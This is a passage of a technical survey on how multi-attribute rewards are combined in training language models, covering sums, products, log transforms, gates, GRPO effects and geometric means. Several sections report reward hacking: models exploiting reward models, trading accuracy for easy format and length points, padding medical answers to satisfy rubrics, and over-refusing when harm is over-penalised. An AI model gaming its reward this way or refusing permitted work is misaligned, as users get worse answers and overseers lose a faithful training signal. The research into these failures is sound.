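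Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw rewards raises the probability of the second answer tenfold relative to the first, but training on transformed rewards raises it by only about 1%. Now suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but training on transformed rewards raises the probability of the balanced answer relative to the other by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8.

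This calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which is valid only if judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. Wang and colleagues assume this only for a given prompt and answer, so the two qualities can still be correlated across answers. Without some such assumption, we can't calculate from separate reward models how likely an answer is to be good in both ways.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM-2-XXS, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, rated it above the original model's median on both attributes. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. The transformed rewards produced more wins, however far training had moved the model from its starting point. The transformed rewards also did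 better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 answers from the original model. Picking answers this way leaves little room for exploiting flaws in the reward models, so the researchers attribute this advantage to the joint-probability effect.

The choice of reference mattered as much as the curve. On helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid function made no difference, and applying the function without subtracting the reference gave worse results than the raw reward. The full transformation also reduced some bad habits of models trained on raw rewards, which tended to format answers as lists and tell people to consult a doctor or lawyer.

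*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on a single reward and compared its answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. The model trained on the raw reward won only 0.1% of the comparisons, because it had learned to exploit the reward model. The log-sigmoid reward raised this to 47.6%, still slightly worse than no training. Using σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm gave 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, and taking the log of a probability removes its lower bound. But the two methods also used different reference rewards, so the logarithm may not explain the whole difference. Because the experiment used only one reward, it couldn't test how well either method combines attributes.

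### Rewards inspired by the Inada conditions

Economists often assume that a utility function satisfies the Inada conditions. In terms of bread, they are:

- More bread always adds utility.
- Each extra loaf adds less than the one before.
- The value of an extra loaf falls to zero as the supply becomes unlimited.
- The value of an extra loaf rises to infinity as the supply runs out.

The logarithm satisfies all four. The curve −exp(−x) fails the last one, since its slope at zero is only 1.

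*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to chatbots. Its example is a prisoner who asks about common ways to escape from jail. One answer recommends destroying the building, and another mentions a broken window but warns of harm. Adding the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can give both answers the same total, even though the first is dangerous.

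Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried several settings on validation data and chose a harmlessness reward of ln(r + 1) when the raw score r is above zero and 2r when it is below. An answer that scores −3 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness then gets −6 + 4 = −2, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91. A plain sum would give both answers 1. Since the curve is a straight line below zero, it doesn't satisfy the fourth Inada condition, and they call it only "Inada-inspired".

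They trained Gemma 2B on the sum of this harmlessness reward and the raw helpfulness reward, and compared it with the same model trained on the plain sum. A larger model judged the answers. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two show the results with one part of the curve removed. Win rates exclude ties.

| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Ties | Helpfulness win rate | Ties |
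|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log above zero, slope 2 below | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Log above zero, slope 1 below | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Slope 1 above zero, slope 2 below | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

With the log but no extra penalty for harmful answers, the model often avoided answering, and its helpfulness fell sharply. It did nearly as well as the full version with the extra penalty and no log. Its two win rates then averaged 62.5%, against 63.5% for the full version, and it was slightly ahead if ties count as half a win. So most of the benefit came from doubling the penalty for harmful answers, and the logarithm contributed little. The comparison also left out a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness, which might have done as well.

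### When the designer doesn't know what matters

Diminishing returns can also protect an attribute whose importance is uncertain. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses this in relation to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In its example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. There is a 50.1% chance that its designers want it to spend time on the left and a 49.9% chance that they prefer the right. If each turn on the correct square is worth 1, the robot does best to go left and stay there forever, because switching sides wastes turns in the middle.

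Armstrong then makes the returns diminish very slowly. After n turns on a square, the next one is worth 1/(ln n + 1), which is 0.30 after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. The robot now keeps returning to both squares, as long as neither probability is zero, because the returns diminish with the total time spent on each square. If a concave function were instead applied to each turn separately, every turn on the left would have the same value and the robot would never leave.

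The robot's choice also depends on which squares are available. If it can also stand on a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand one, its expected reward there is 0.60 per turn, against 0.501 on the left, so it chooses this compromise even with linear rewards.

Armstrong's earlier essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* compares the average with the minimum. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them and 100 of the rest, but it doesn't know which 100. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on a variable raises it only to about 14. Some variables are "stiff", meaning that they take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

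If the agent maximises the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the others. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, it spends something on the unknown variables but almost nothing on the stiff ones. If it maximises the expected minimum of the 105, it raises the known variables and the ordinary unknown ones to the same level. It neglects the stiff variables only when there are so few that it can hope none of them matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none matters is about 1.4%, so the agent has to raise them too.

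Armstrong prefers the minimum because human values may be fragile, so that losing one important thing would spoil the rest. This assumes that the variables can't make up for one another. If they can, the average is better. The agent still weighs possibilities by their probability and takes the minimum only within each one. A stricter rule would take the worst case over all the possibilities. If exactly one of 1,000 variables were essential, an agent following that rule would treat all of them as essential. Once one variable was ruined, the agent would sacrifice nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

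The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* challenges the whole approach. An agent that maximises a weighted average of possible utility functions can sacrifice the true one if doing so increases enough of the others. Giving the true function a weight of 10% determines how the agent trades it off against the rest, but doesn't reserve 10% of the agent's resources for it. In a comment on the essay, Armstrong replies that this is a problem only if the true function is roughly linear in resources.

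A short calculation supports the reply. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between two possible goals, with probabilities w and 1 − w. If both are linear, everything goes to the more probable goal. If both are logarithmic, the agent chooses the share s that maximises

w ln s + (1 − w) ln(1 − s)

Setting the slope to zero gives w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), so s = w. A goal with a 10% probability now gets 10% of the resources. But this protects only goals on the agent's list, and *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* questions whether people's true utility function, if there is one, would be on it.

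### Near-zero scores, worst attributes and coincidence

The logarithm falls without limit as an attribute approaches zero. A judge's harmlessness ratings of 0.01 and 0.0001 both mean that an answer is very harmful, but their logs differ by 4.6, as much as the logs of 100 and 1. A single rating of exactly zero makes the lifetime total minus infinity, so an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes gets the same total as one that fails every time.

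The logarithm is minus infinity at zero, which is appropriate for some purposes but not others. An investor who loses everything has nothing left to grow, and a proof with a step that is certain to be wrong is certain to fail, so minus infinity is appropriate in both cases. But a year without income isn't infinitely bad, and neither is one useless answer to one customer. If the logarithm is meant to represent diminishing value, the designer can instead use a curve that stays finite at zero, such as ln(x + 1) or −exp(−x).

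The minimum has no such problem at zero, but it ignores every attribute except the worst. It scores (2, 9) the same as (2, 2) and below (2.1, 2.1). A variant called leximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst attributes, but it still rejects any loss to the worst attribute, however large the gain elsewhere. If there are many attributes, almost any action makes one of them slightly worse, so the agent may do nothing. The minimum is more useful for correcting an existing imbalance, as in *MINT* (2026), where training on the worse of two scores raised the weaker one from 0.37 to 0.64.

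Adding separately transformed attributes gives no credit for good values that occur together, whatever the curve, as the tie between P and R under the sum of logs showed. Suppose one agent serves two customers at (4, 4) and (0, 0), and another serves them at (4, 0) and (0, 4). If each attribute is transformed by −exp(−x), both agents total −2.04. But if customers need both attributes, the first agent has satisfied one customer and the second has satisfied none.

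Reading the logs as joint probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If the scores in P and R, divided by 10, are each answer's chances of being correct and of being safe, the expected number of answers that are both correct and safe is 0.82 in P and 0.18 in R, although their sums of logs are equal.

To reward coincidence, the designer has to transform the combined score as well as the separate attributes. One way is to replace each row's score with its equally good balanced level, as in the first table:

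−(1/k) × ln((e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₙ)) / n)

This is a smooth version of the minimum, and it ranks single rows exactly as the sum of −exp(−kx) does. But with k = 1, the agent with rows (4, 4) and (0, 0) now totals 4, while the agent with rows (4, 0) and (0, 4) totals 1.35.

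## What learning systems do with each formula

A formula can give a balanced response the highest score and still produce an agent that neglects one attribute, because the agent learns only from the responses it produces. The log-sigmoid and Inada-inspired experiments tested two curves to address this problem. Several other studies from 2026 compare sums with products, minimums and related rules. In all the language-model studies, a period is one response.

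### How GRPO uses a score

Most of these studies train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and the formula turns each response's attributes into one score. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

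Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and each can earn a point for accuracy, format and length.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

C is the only correct answer, but training makes the model less likely to give it. If accuracy counted three times as much, C would score 3 and have the highest advantage, 1.41. Multiplying the component scores instead would give all four answers a score of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

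Changing a formula's zero or unit doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancel the change. If a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on which answers have the higher one, so scores of 0 and 0.001 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Because GRPO rescales each group separately, a prompt whose scores differ widely gets no more weight than one whose scores barely differ. GRPO therefore doesn't exactly maximise the sum of period utilities.

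### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length, as reported in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. The average answer also became much shorter.

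The summed reward still gave its highest score to an answer that was correct, well formatted and short. But format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer already earns two of the three points. Once most answers are like this, few groups contain a correct one for GRPO to reinforce. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% by the end.

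Yuan and colleagues' remedy keeps the sum but recalculates the weights during training. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is

wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (S₁V₁P₁ + … + S_K V_K P_K)

With their default settings, the three factors are

Sᵢ = ln(1 + e^(5(m − mᵢ)))

Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/mᵢ

Pᵢ = ln(1 + e^(−5Δᵢ))

where mᵢ is the recent average of reward i, m is the mean of these averages, σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation and Δᵢ is its latest change. A reward therefore gets more weight if it lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot for its size, or has stopped improving.

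Suppose the averages are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for each of the other two, close to the figures at step 40. If all three rewards are yes-or-no and none has just changed, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.06 each. A wrong answer that passes on format and length then scores 0.13, while a correct answer that fails on both scores 2.87.

With these weights, average accuracy on the benchmarks reached 60.7%, compared with 45.9% under a fixed weighting of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others. Under the fixed weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes on both.

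The result is less favourable to adaptive weights if accuracy isn't the main goal. The average of the three benchmark scores was 75 with equal fixed weights and 67 with adaptive ones, because the more accurate model did worse on format and length. Adaptive weights also don't reflect how much a designer values each attribute, since they change depending on which attributes the model currently does poorly on.

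GRPO caused part of the damage. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model on the equally weighted sum with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict scores, and with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. Average accuracy was 54.3% with PPO and 52.5% with GDPO, much closer to the untrained model's 55.9%. The choice of weights mattered little when the rewards rose and fell together. In a test with scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, adaptive weights raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

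### Criteria that must hold together

Rewards for open-ended questions often come from a rubric, a checklist that an AI judge applies to each response. The score is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way on medical rubrics and measured coverage, the score on checklists of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training.

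Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. An AI judge scored both measures, but judges from two model families, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

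The researchers then grouped the same criteria by phase of the consultation, without changing their wording. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it, and its weight is the total weight of its criteria. The score is therefore a product within each group and a sum across groups. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, a small increase in pᵢ always adds the same amount to the expected reward, in proportion to the criterion's weight. Under grouping, if the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises at the rate

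(weight of the group / total weight) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group

Suppose a group has three criteria of weight 1, which the model meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Ignoring the division by total weight, meeting any one criterion adds 1 to the expected reward under the sum. Under grouping, meeting an easy criterion adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54, and meeting the hard one adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, so the model gains most by learning the hard one. But if two of the criteria are hard, with probabilities of 0.05 each, meeting either one adds only 3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The model then has less incentive to learn either of them first than it would under the sum.

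### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also found a way to detect bad incentives without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how much each reward changed. The last column shows their full method, which also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause naming something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail.

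| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning changed each reward by about one point, so changes of that size may be noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the reward substantially and removing the key advice barely lowers it, so a model can gain by doing both. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item but barely penalises the missing advice. Only the full method clearly penalises a needless test, because no criterion on the original checklists forbids one.

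Training gave the following results, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Full method, one group only | 36.9 | 33.5 |
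| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Limiting the length hardly helped, so long answers weren't the main cause. Partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as the strict rule, and the researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is better. Their evidence is against scoring each criterion separately and adding the results, but it doesn't show that the scores have to be multiplied instead.

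Even with the full method, appropriateness scores are 17 points lower than the untrained model's. Answers average 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The researchers attribute this to the reward still being a sum over groups, so that extra material still raises the reward. However, the version with only one group has no sum over groups and did no better, so the summing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

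In the same study, the weighted sum did less harm in other subjects. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, and rose by 16 in writing. Simple grouping recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for the full method. Science criteria often require a complete derivation, which a model can't satisfy by mentioning the right term.

### A model of two rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, reduce the problem to two yes-or-no rewards. The primary reward R_P might be for correctness, and the auxiliary reward R_A for brevity. In their model, an agent chooses among three actions:

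- One earns neither reward.
- The brevity-favouring action is always brief, and is also correct with probability η.
- The correctness-favouring action is both correct and brief with probability η. Otherwise it is correct but long with probability ρ, and earns nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Let f(R_P, R_A) be the within-period formula. If f is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two rewards doesn't change the score, the brevity-favouring action has the higher expected score by

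(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. Otherwise, the brevity-favouring action always earns one reward, while the correctness-favouring action may earn none. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the correctness-favouring action is right 91% of the time and the brevity-favouring action 10% of the time. A plain sum still favours the brevity-favouring action, by 1.10 to 1.01.

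Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the brevity-favouring action, even if the agent starts with a strong preference for the other. The theorem holds for every symmetric formula in which one success scores more than none and a second success never lowers the score, provided η and ρ are below 1. It covers only a single prompt and replaces GRPO's random updates with their averages, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a real language model.

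Convergence to brevity can also be correct. If the designer's true values are w_P for correctness and w_A for brevity, the correctness-favouring action is better only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. A designer who really values the two equally should accept the agent's choice.

The theorem also applies to a product if a designer adds a small constant to each factor to avoid scores of zero, as in (0.01 + R_P)(0.01 + R_A). This formula is symmetric and scores one success slightly higher than none. The difference in expected score is tiny, but GRPO magnifies it. In a group with no correct answers, the brief ones get the same advantage as they would under a sum. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on such a formula, so how quickly this would happen in practice is unknown.

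### Making brevity depend on correctness

Their solution is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

They call this a gate. The constant λ sets how much brevity adds, and it is 1 in the experiments. The next table compares the gate with the average and the minimum of the two rewards. The average trains a model in the same way as the sum, and for yes-or-no rewards the minimum equals the product.

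| Answer | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong but brief | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate is a case of Keeney's formula between the sum and the product, k₁f + k₂g + (1 − k₁ − k₂)fg. With f for correctness and g for brevity, k₁ is 1/(1 + λ) and k₂ is 0, so correctness has value on its own and brevity only adds to that value. Li and colleagues prove that in the two-reward model, if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1, GRPO with this formula converges to the correctness-favouring action from any starting point and for any positive λ.

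They then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share of answers correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
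| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The models trained on the sum and the minimum gave only a guess, about nine tokens long. Training with the gate produced answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was five percentage points lower.

Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't help because GRPO rescales the scores. On problems that the model can't yet solve, any positive weight on brevity produces the same advantages. Suppose that none of eight answers is correct and two are brief. The brief answers score 0.1 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.5 with a weight of 0.5, while the others score 0. In both cases, the advantages are 1.73 for the brief answers and −0.58 for the others.

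Another experiment gave an auxiliary reward for negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. A weight of 0.1 on this reward did little harm to Qwen3-4B, which had a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.040. With the gate, the two models scored 0.632 and 0.494, about the same as with training on correctness alone.

The gate also worked for computer programs. Summing the rewards for correctness and speed gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.350, compared with 0.595 for the gate and 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded.

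### Why the minimum also failed

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because under the minimum a single success scores no higher than no successes. In the two-reward model, both actions then have an expected score of η. Yet the minimum did as badly as the sum in the brevity experiment. Li and colleagues explain why the minimum failed with the negative-number reward, where a correct answer can earn the full score on only 5% of problems, but they don't explain why it failed with brevity.

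The figures suggest an explanation that nobody has tested directly. Before training, only about three answers in a thousand were both correct and brief, so about 2% of groups of eight would contain one. Some of these were probably lucky guesses. The trained model's guesses were right about a fifth of the time, so once it began to guess, it would have earned rewards far more often than before. Long, correct solutions earned nothing, so training did not reward the model for learning to solve the problems first and shorten its solutions later.

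The comparison with the gate supports this. The gate differs from the minimum only in giving half credit to correct but long answers, but the model trained on it reached a pass@4 of 0.581, against 0.219 for the model trained on the minimum. It also gave more answers that were both correct and brief, 33.2% against 20.5%. The model trained on the minimum therefore did worse on the minimum itself, so the problem was in the learning, not in what the formula ranks highest.

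A gate has to put one attribute first. Li and colleagues choose it by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes the model least. In every case, this was correctness. They tested the method only on yes-or-no rewards with a clear main goal. Its formula also accepts graded scores, but we can only guess whether it would work as well with them. With a person's health and income, perhaps neither deserves to come first.

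### Geometric means in molecule design and online shopping

Gao and colleagues made the best direct comparison between a sum and a geometric mean, using models that modify molecules for use as drugs. A modification succeeds if it improves every property that needs improving, by a set margin, and keeps the others close to their original values. They started from a version of the language model Mistral that other researchers had trained on this task.

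| Training | Success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse, and switching to the geometric mean improved it. Rescaling the properties with sigmoid curves, so that meeting the required margin counts equally for each, raised the success rate by another nine percentage points.

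When the reward is the geometric mean G of n scores, the marginal value of score rⱼ is G/(n × rⱼ). With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, G is 0.4, so the marginal value is 1 for the lower score and 0.25 for the higher one. Under the arithmetic mean, both are 0.5. The geometric mean therefore rewards the model most for improving its lowest-scoring property.

The success rate requires every property to pass, so it favours rules that don't let one property make up for another. A chemist who would accept a small loss in one property for a large gain in another might rate the arithmetic mean higher.

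The geometric mean worked here, whereas the minimum failed for brevity. One likely reason for the difference is that the scores here are graded, so a model can earn a little more for a partial improvement. Another is that the starting model could already succeed on a third of the tasks when the best of 20 candidates was chosen, while almost none of Qwen3-4B's first answers were both correct and brief. No study has varied these two conditions separately.

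The evidence from online shopping is weaker. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, describes a model that chooses and orders the products, videos and advertisements on a page. For each user, training samples 32 possible pages and predicts how well each would do on clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases. It rescales the predictions for each objective so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes about 1, then replaces the zeros with a floor of 0.0001. The reward is a weighted geometric mean of the resulting scores.

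The floor keeps the reward above zero, but with four equal weights, being the worst of the 32 on one objective would still multiply a page's reward by 0.0001^(1/4), or 0.1. The same page can have different utilities in different groups because the scale depends on the other pages in the group.

The ByteDance team compared this with three other methods. The figures are predicted gains over the pages that the company's previous system had shown.

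| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| HERO | 7.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales, and GDPO did best on clicks. But the results varied a lot from day to day, and the team doesn't claim the ranking is statistically significant. The table compares whole training methods, so it can't show how much the geometric mean contributed. In a live test, sales per user rose by 2.6%, but the new system had replaced the old one entirely, so the gain can't be attributed to the geometric mean alone.

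### When every response scores the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the scores are equal. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, use this fact to explain why models learn some rewards more slowly than others. If a response earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

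With eight responses, this is 99% when p is 0.5, and 34% when p is 0.05.

Zheng and colleagues apply the formula to rewards that a learner later adds, but it can also show the effect of multiplying them. Suppose a response has a 10% chance of earning each of two independent rewards, and so a 1% chance of earning both. Only 8% of groups of eight responses then contain different scores under a product or minimum, compared with 81% under a sum. With five independent rewards that each have a 50% chance, the product gives different scores in only 22% of groups. Likewise, when all the criteria in the clinical study were grouped together, about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses had identical rewards.

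Larger groups should help. Zheng and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 32 while keeping the total number of responses per step at 2,048, and their models learned the required format sooner with larger groups. For the product in the example, raising the group size from 8 to 32 would increase the share of useful groups from 8% to 28%, but none of these studies tested larger groups on a product.

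Products of graded scores tie less often. If the correctness scores in a group are 0.01 and 0.02, the products are small but different, and GRPO magnifies the difference. This magnification can be a disadvantage when the difference is only a judge's error. A minimum produces more ties than a product because it depends only on the worst attribute.

Designers often replace the minimum with a smooth version, like the one at the end of the previous section. Gao and colleagues used one with GDPO, which turns each property's score into a separate advantage. Advantages can be negative, so a geometric mean wouldn't work. The smooth minimum had a success rate of 37.3%, against 9.5% for the arithmetic mean, but the comparison didn't include a plain minimum.

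Smoothing may be unnecessary with GRPO if its only purpose is to remove the minimum's kink, because GRPO uses only each response's score and never differentiates the reward formula. If the model gives one response with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its expected reward is linear in p, whatever formula produced the two scores. Smoothing can still be useful because it gives some credit for improving attributes other than the worst.

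Rewards are extremely sparse for robots that have to satisfy several conditions at once. In *PlatoLTL* (2026), by Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to perform tasks such as holding a cube at a particular position and angle. The arm almost never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task. With an additional signal for getting closer, it succeeded in 76% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task.

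A plain minimum is a poor signal for this purpose. Suppose the cube is at 0 on a line, its destination is at 10, and the empty gripper gets two scores, each the negative of its distance from one of these points. At the cube, the scores are 0 and −10, so the minimum is −10. Halfway between the points, both scores are −5, so the minimum is −5, and maximizing the signal moves the gripper to a place where there is nothing to pick up. Cloete and colleagues therefore make the signal depend first on grasping the cube, and count the distance to the destination only once the gripper is holding it.

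## Zeros, units and the trade-offs a formula implies

Most examples so far scored each attribute from 0 to 10. Real measurements come in years, dollars or points from a reward model, and someone has to decide where each scale starts and how large its units are. The table compares the rows (2, 8) and (4, 5) before and after changing the scale of the first attribute.

| First attribute | Rows | Sum | Product | Sum of logs | Minimum |
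|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 8) and (4, 5) | 10 and 9 | 16 and 20 | 2.77 and 3.00 | 2 and 4 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (20, 8) and (40, 5) | 28 and 45 | 160 and 200 | 5.08 and 5.30 | 8 and 5 |
| Increased by 2 | (4, 8) and (6, 5) | 12 and 11 | 32 and 30 | 3.47 and 3.40 | 4 and 5 |

Multiplying the first attribute by 10 reverses the ranking under the sum, because that attribute now counts ten times as much. Both products grow tenfold, so their order stays the same. Adding 2 to the first attribute instead raises both sums by 2, which preserves their order, but it reverses the ranking under the product. Since (a + 2) × b = ab + 2b, each product rises by twice the second attribute, which is 16 for the first row and 10 for the second.

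Scores need comparable units to be added and a meaningful zero to be multiplied. Income has the same zero in dollars and euros, so a product ranks options identically in either currency. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros, so a product that includes temperature can give different rankings on the two scales. Tripling the correctness score doesn't make correctness more important in a product, because it triples the total for every option. A designer can give correctness more weight with an exponent, as in correctness² × brevity.

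The sum of logs ranks single rows the same way as the product, so it needs the same zero. It also needs a unit if the agent can choose when to stop. In the earlier stopping example, an agent at 0.5 on both attributes did best to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same agent would be at 50 on both, score 7.82 per step and do best to continue. The minimum needs both a common zero and a common unit because it compares the attributes directly. Adding 2 happened not to change its ranking, but adding 4 would have reversed it, with scores of 6 against 5.

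Every formula also implies a trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that makes up for losing a unit of another. In a weighted sum, this rate is the ratio of the two weights, whatever the scores. In a product ab, a small loss in a lowers the product by b times its size, and a small gain in b raises it by a times its size, so a unit of a is worth b/a units of b. When a = 2 and b = 8, the rate is 4. If the zero of a is moved so that every score on it rises by 2, the rate for the same outcome falls to 8/4 = 2, which halves the importance of a relative to b.

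### Negative values and floors

Multiplying attributes can give a higher reward to a worse outcome when an attribute can be negative. The documentation for EthicsAI's *MultiObjectiveProduct*, a reward for agents in a simulated electricity grid, gives an example. At each time step, the reward multiplies a comfort score between 0 and 1 by an overconsumption score, which originally ran from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). An agent with −0.9 for overconsumption would get −0.9 with full comfort but −0.09 with a comfort score of 0.1, so it would gain by making people less comfortable. If both attributes could be negative, two scores of −0.9 would give a reward of 0.81.

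The developers avoid this by rescaling overconsumption to run from 0 to 1. A score of −0.9 becomes 0.05, and the reward becomes 0.005. But the rescaling also sets the worst overconsumption score to 0, where comfort has no effect on the reward. Other shifts would also remove the negative values, and they can lead to different choices. For example, one option might have a comfort of 0.8 and an original overconsumption score of 0, and another a comfort of 0.55 and an original score of 0.6. On the developers' scale, the second option has the higher reward, 0.44 against 0.40. If overconsumption ran from 1 to 3 instead, the first would have the higher reward, 1.6 against 1.43.

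Designers often deal with zeros by setting a floor, a small positive number that replaces anything lower. The size of the floor matters more for some formulas than for others. Suppose one agent scores (0.9, 0.9) in 95 episodes and (0, 0.9) in five, while a steadier agent scores (0.8, 0.8) in all 100. With a floor of 0.01, the first agent's sum of logs is −43.6, slightly better than the steadier agent's −44.6. With a floor of 0.001, the first agent's sum drops to −55.1, which is worse than the steadier agent's. If the two scores in each episode are instead multiplied and the products added up, the first agent totals about 77 and the steadier one 64 with either floor.

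The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses geometric means in its Gender Inequality Index. Some countries had no women in parliament, so in 2010 UNDP replaced their zeros with 0.1%. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) calls this replacement a "fudge" and asks why UNDP didn't choose 0.01% or 0.001%. Anand argues that an index that can't handle valid data should be dropped. Replacing only the zeros also means that a true value of 0.05% would score worse than no women at all. Raising both to 0.1% avoids this, but treats them as equal.

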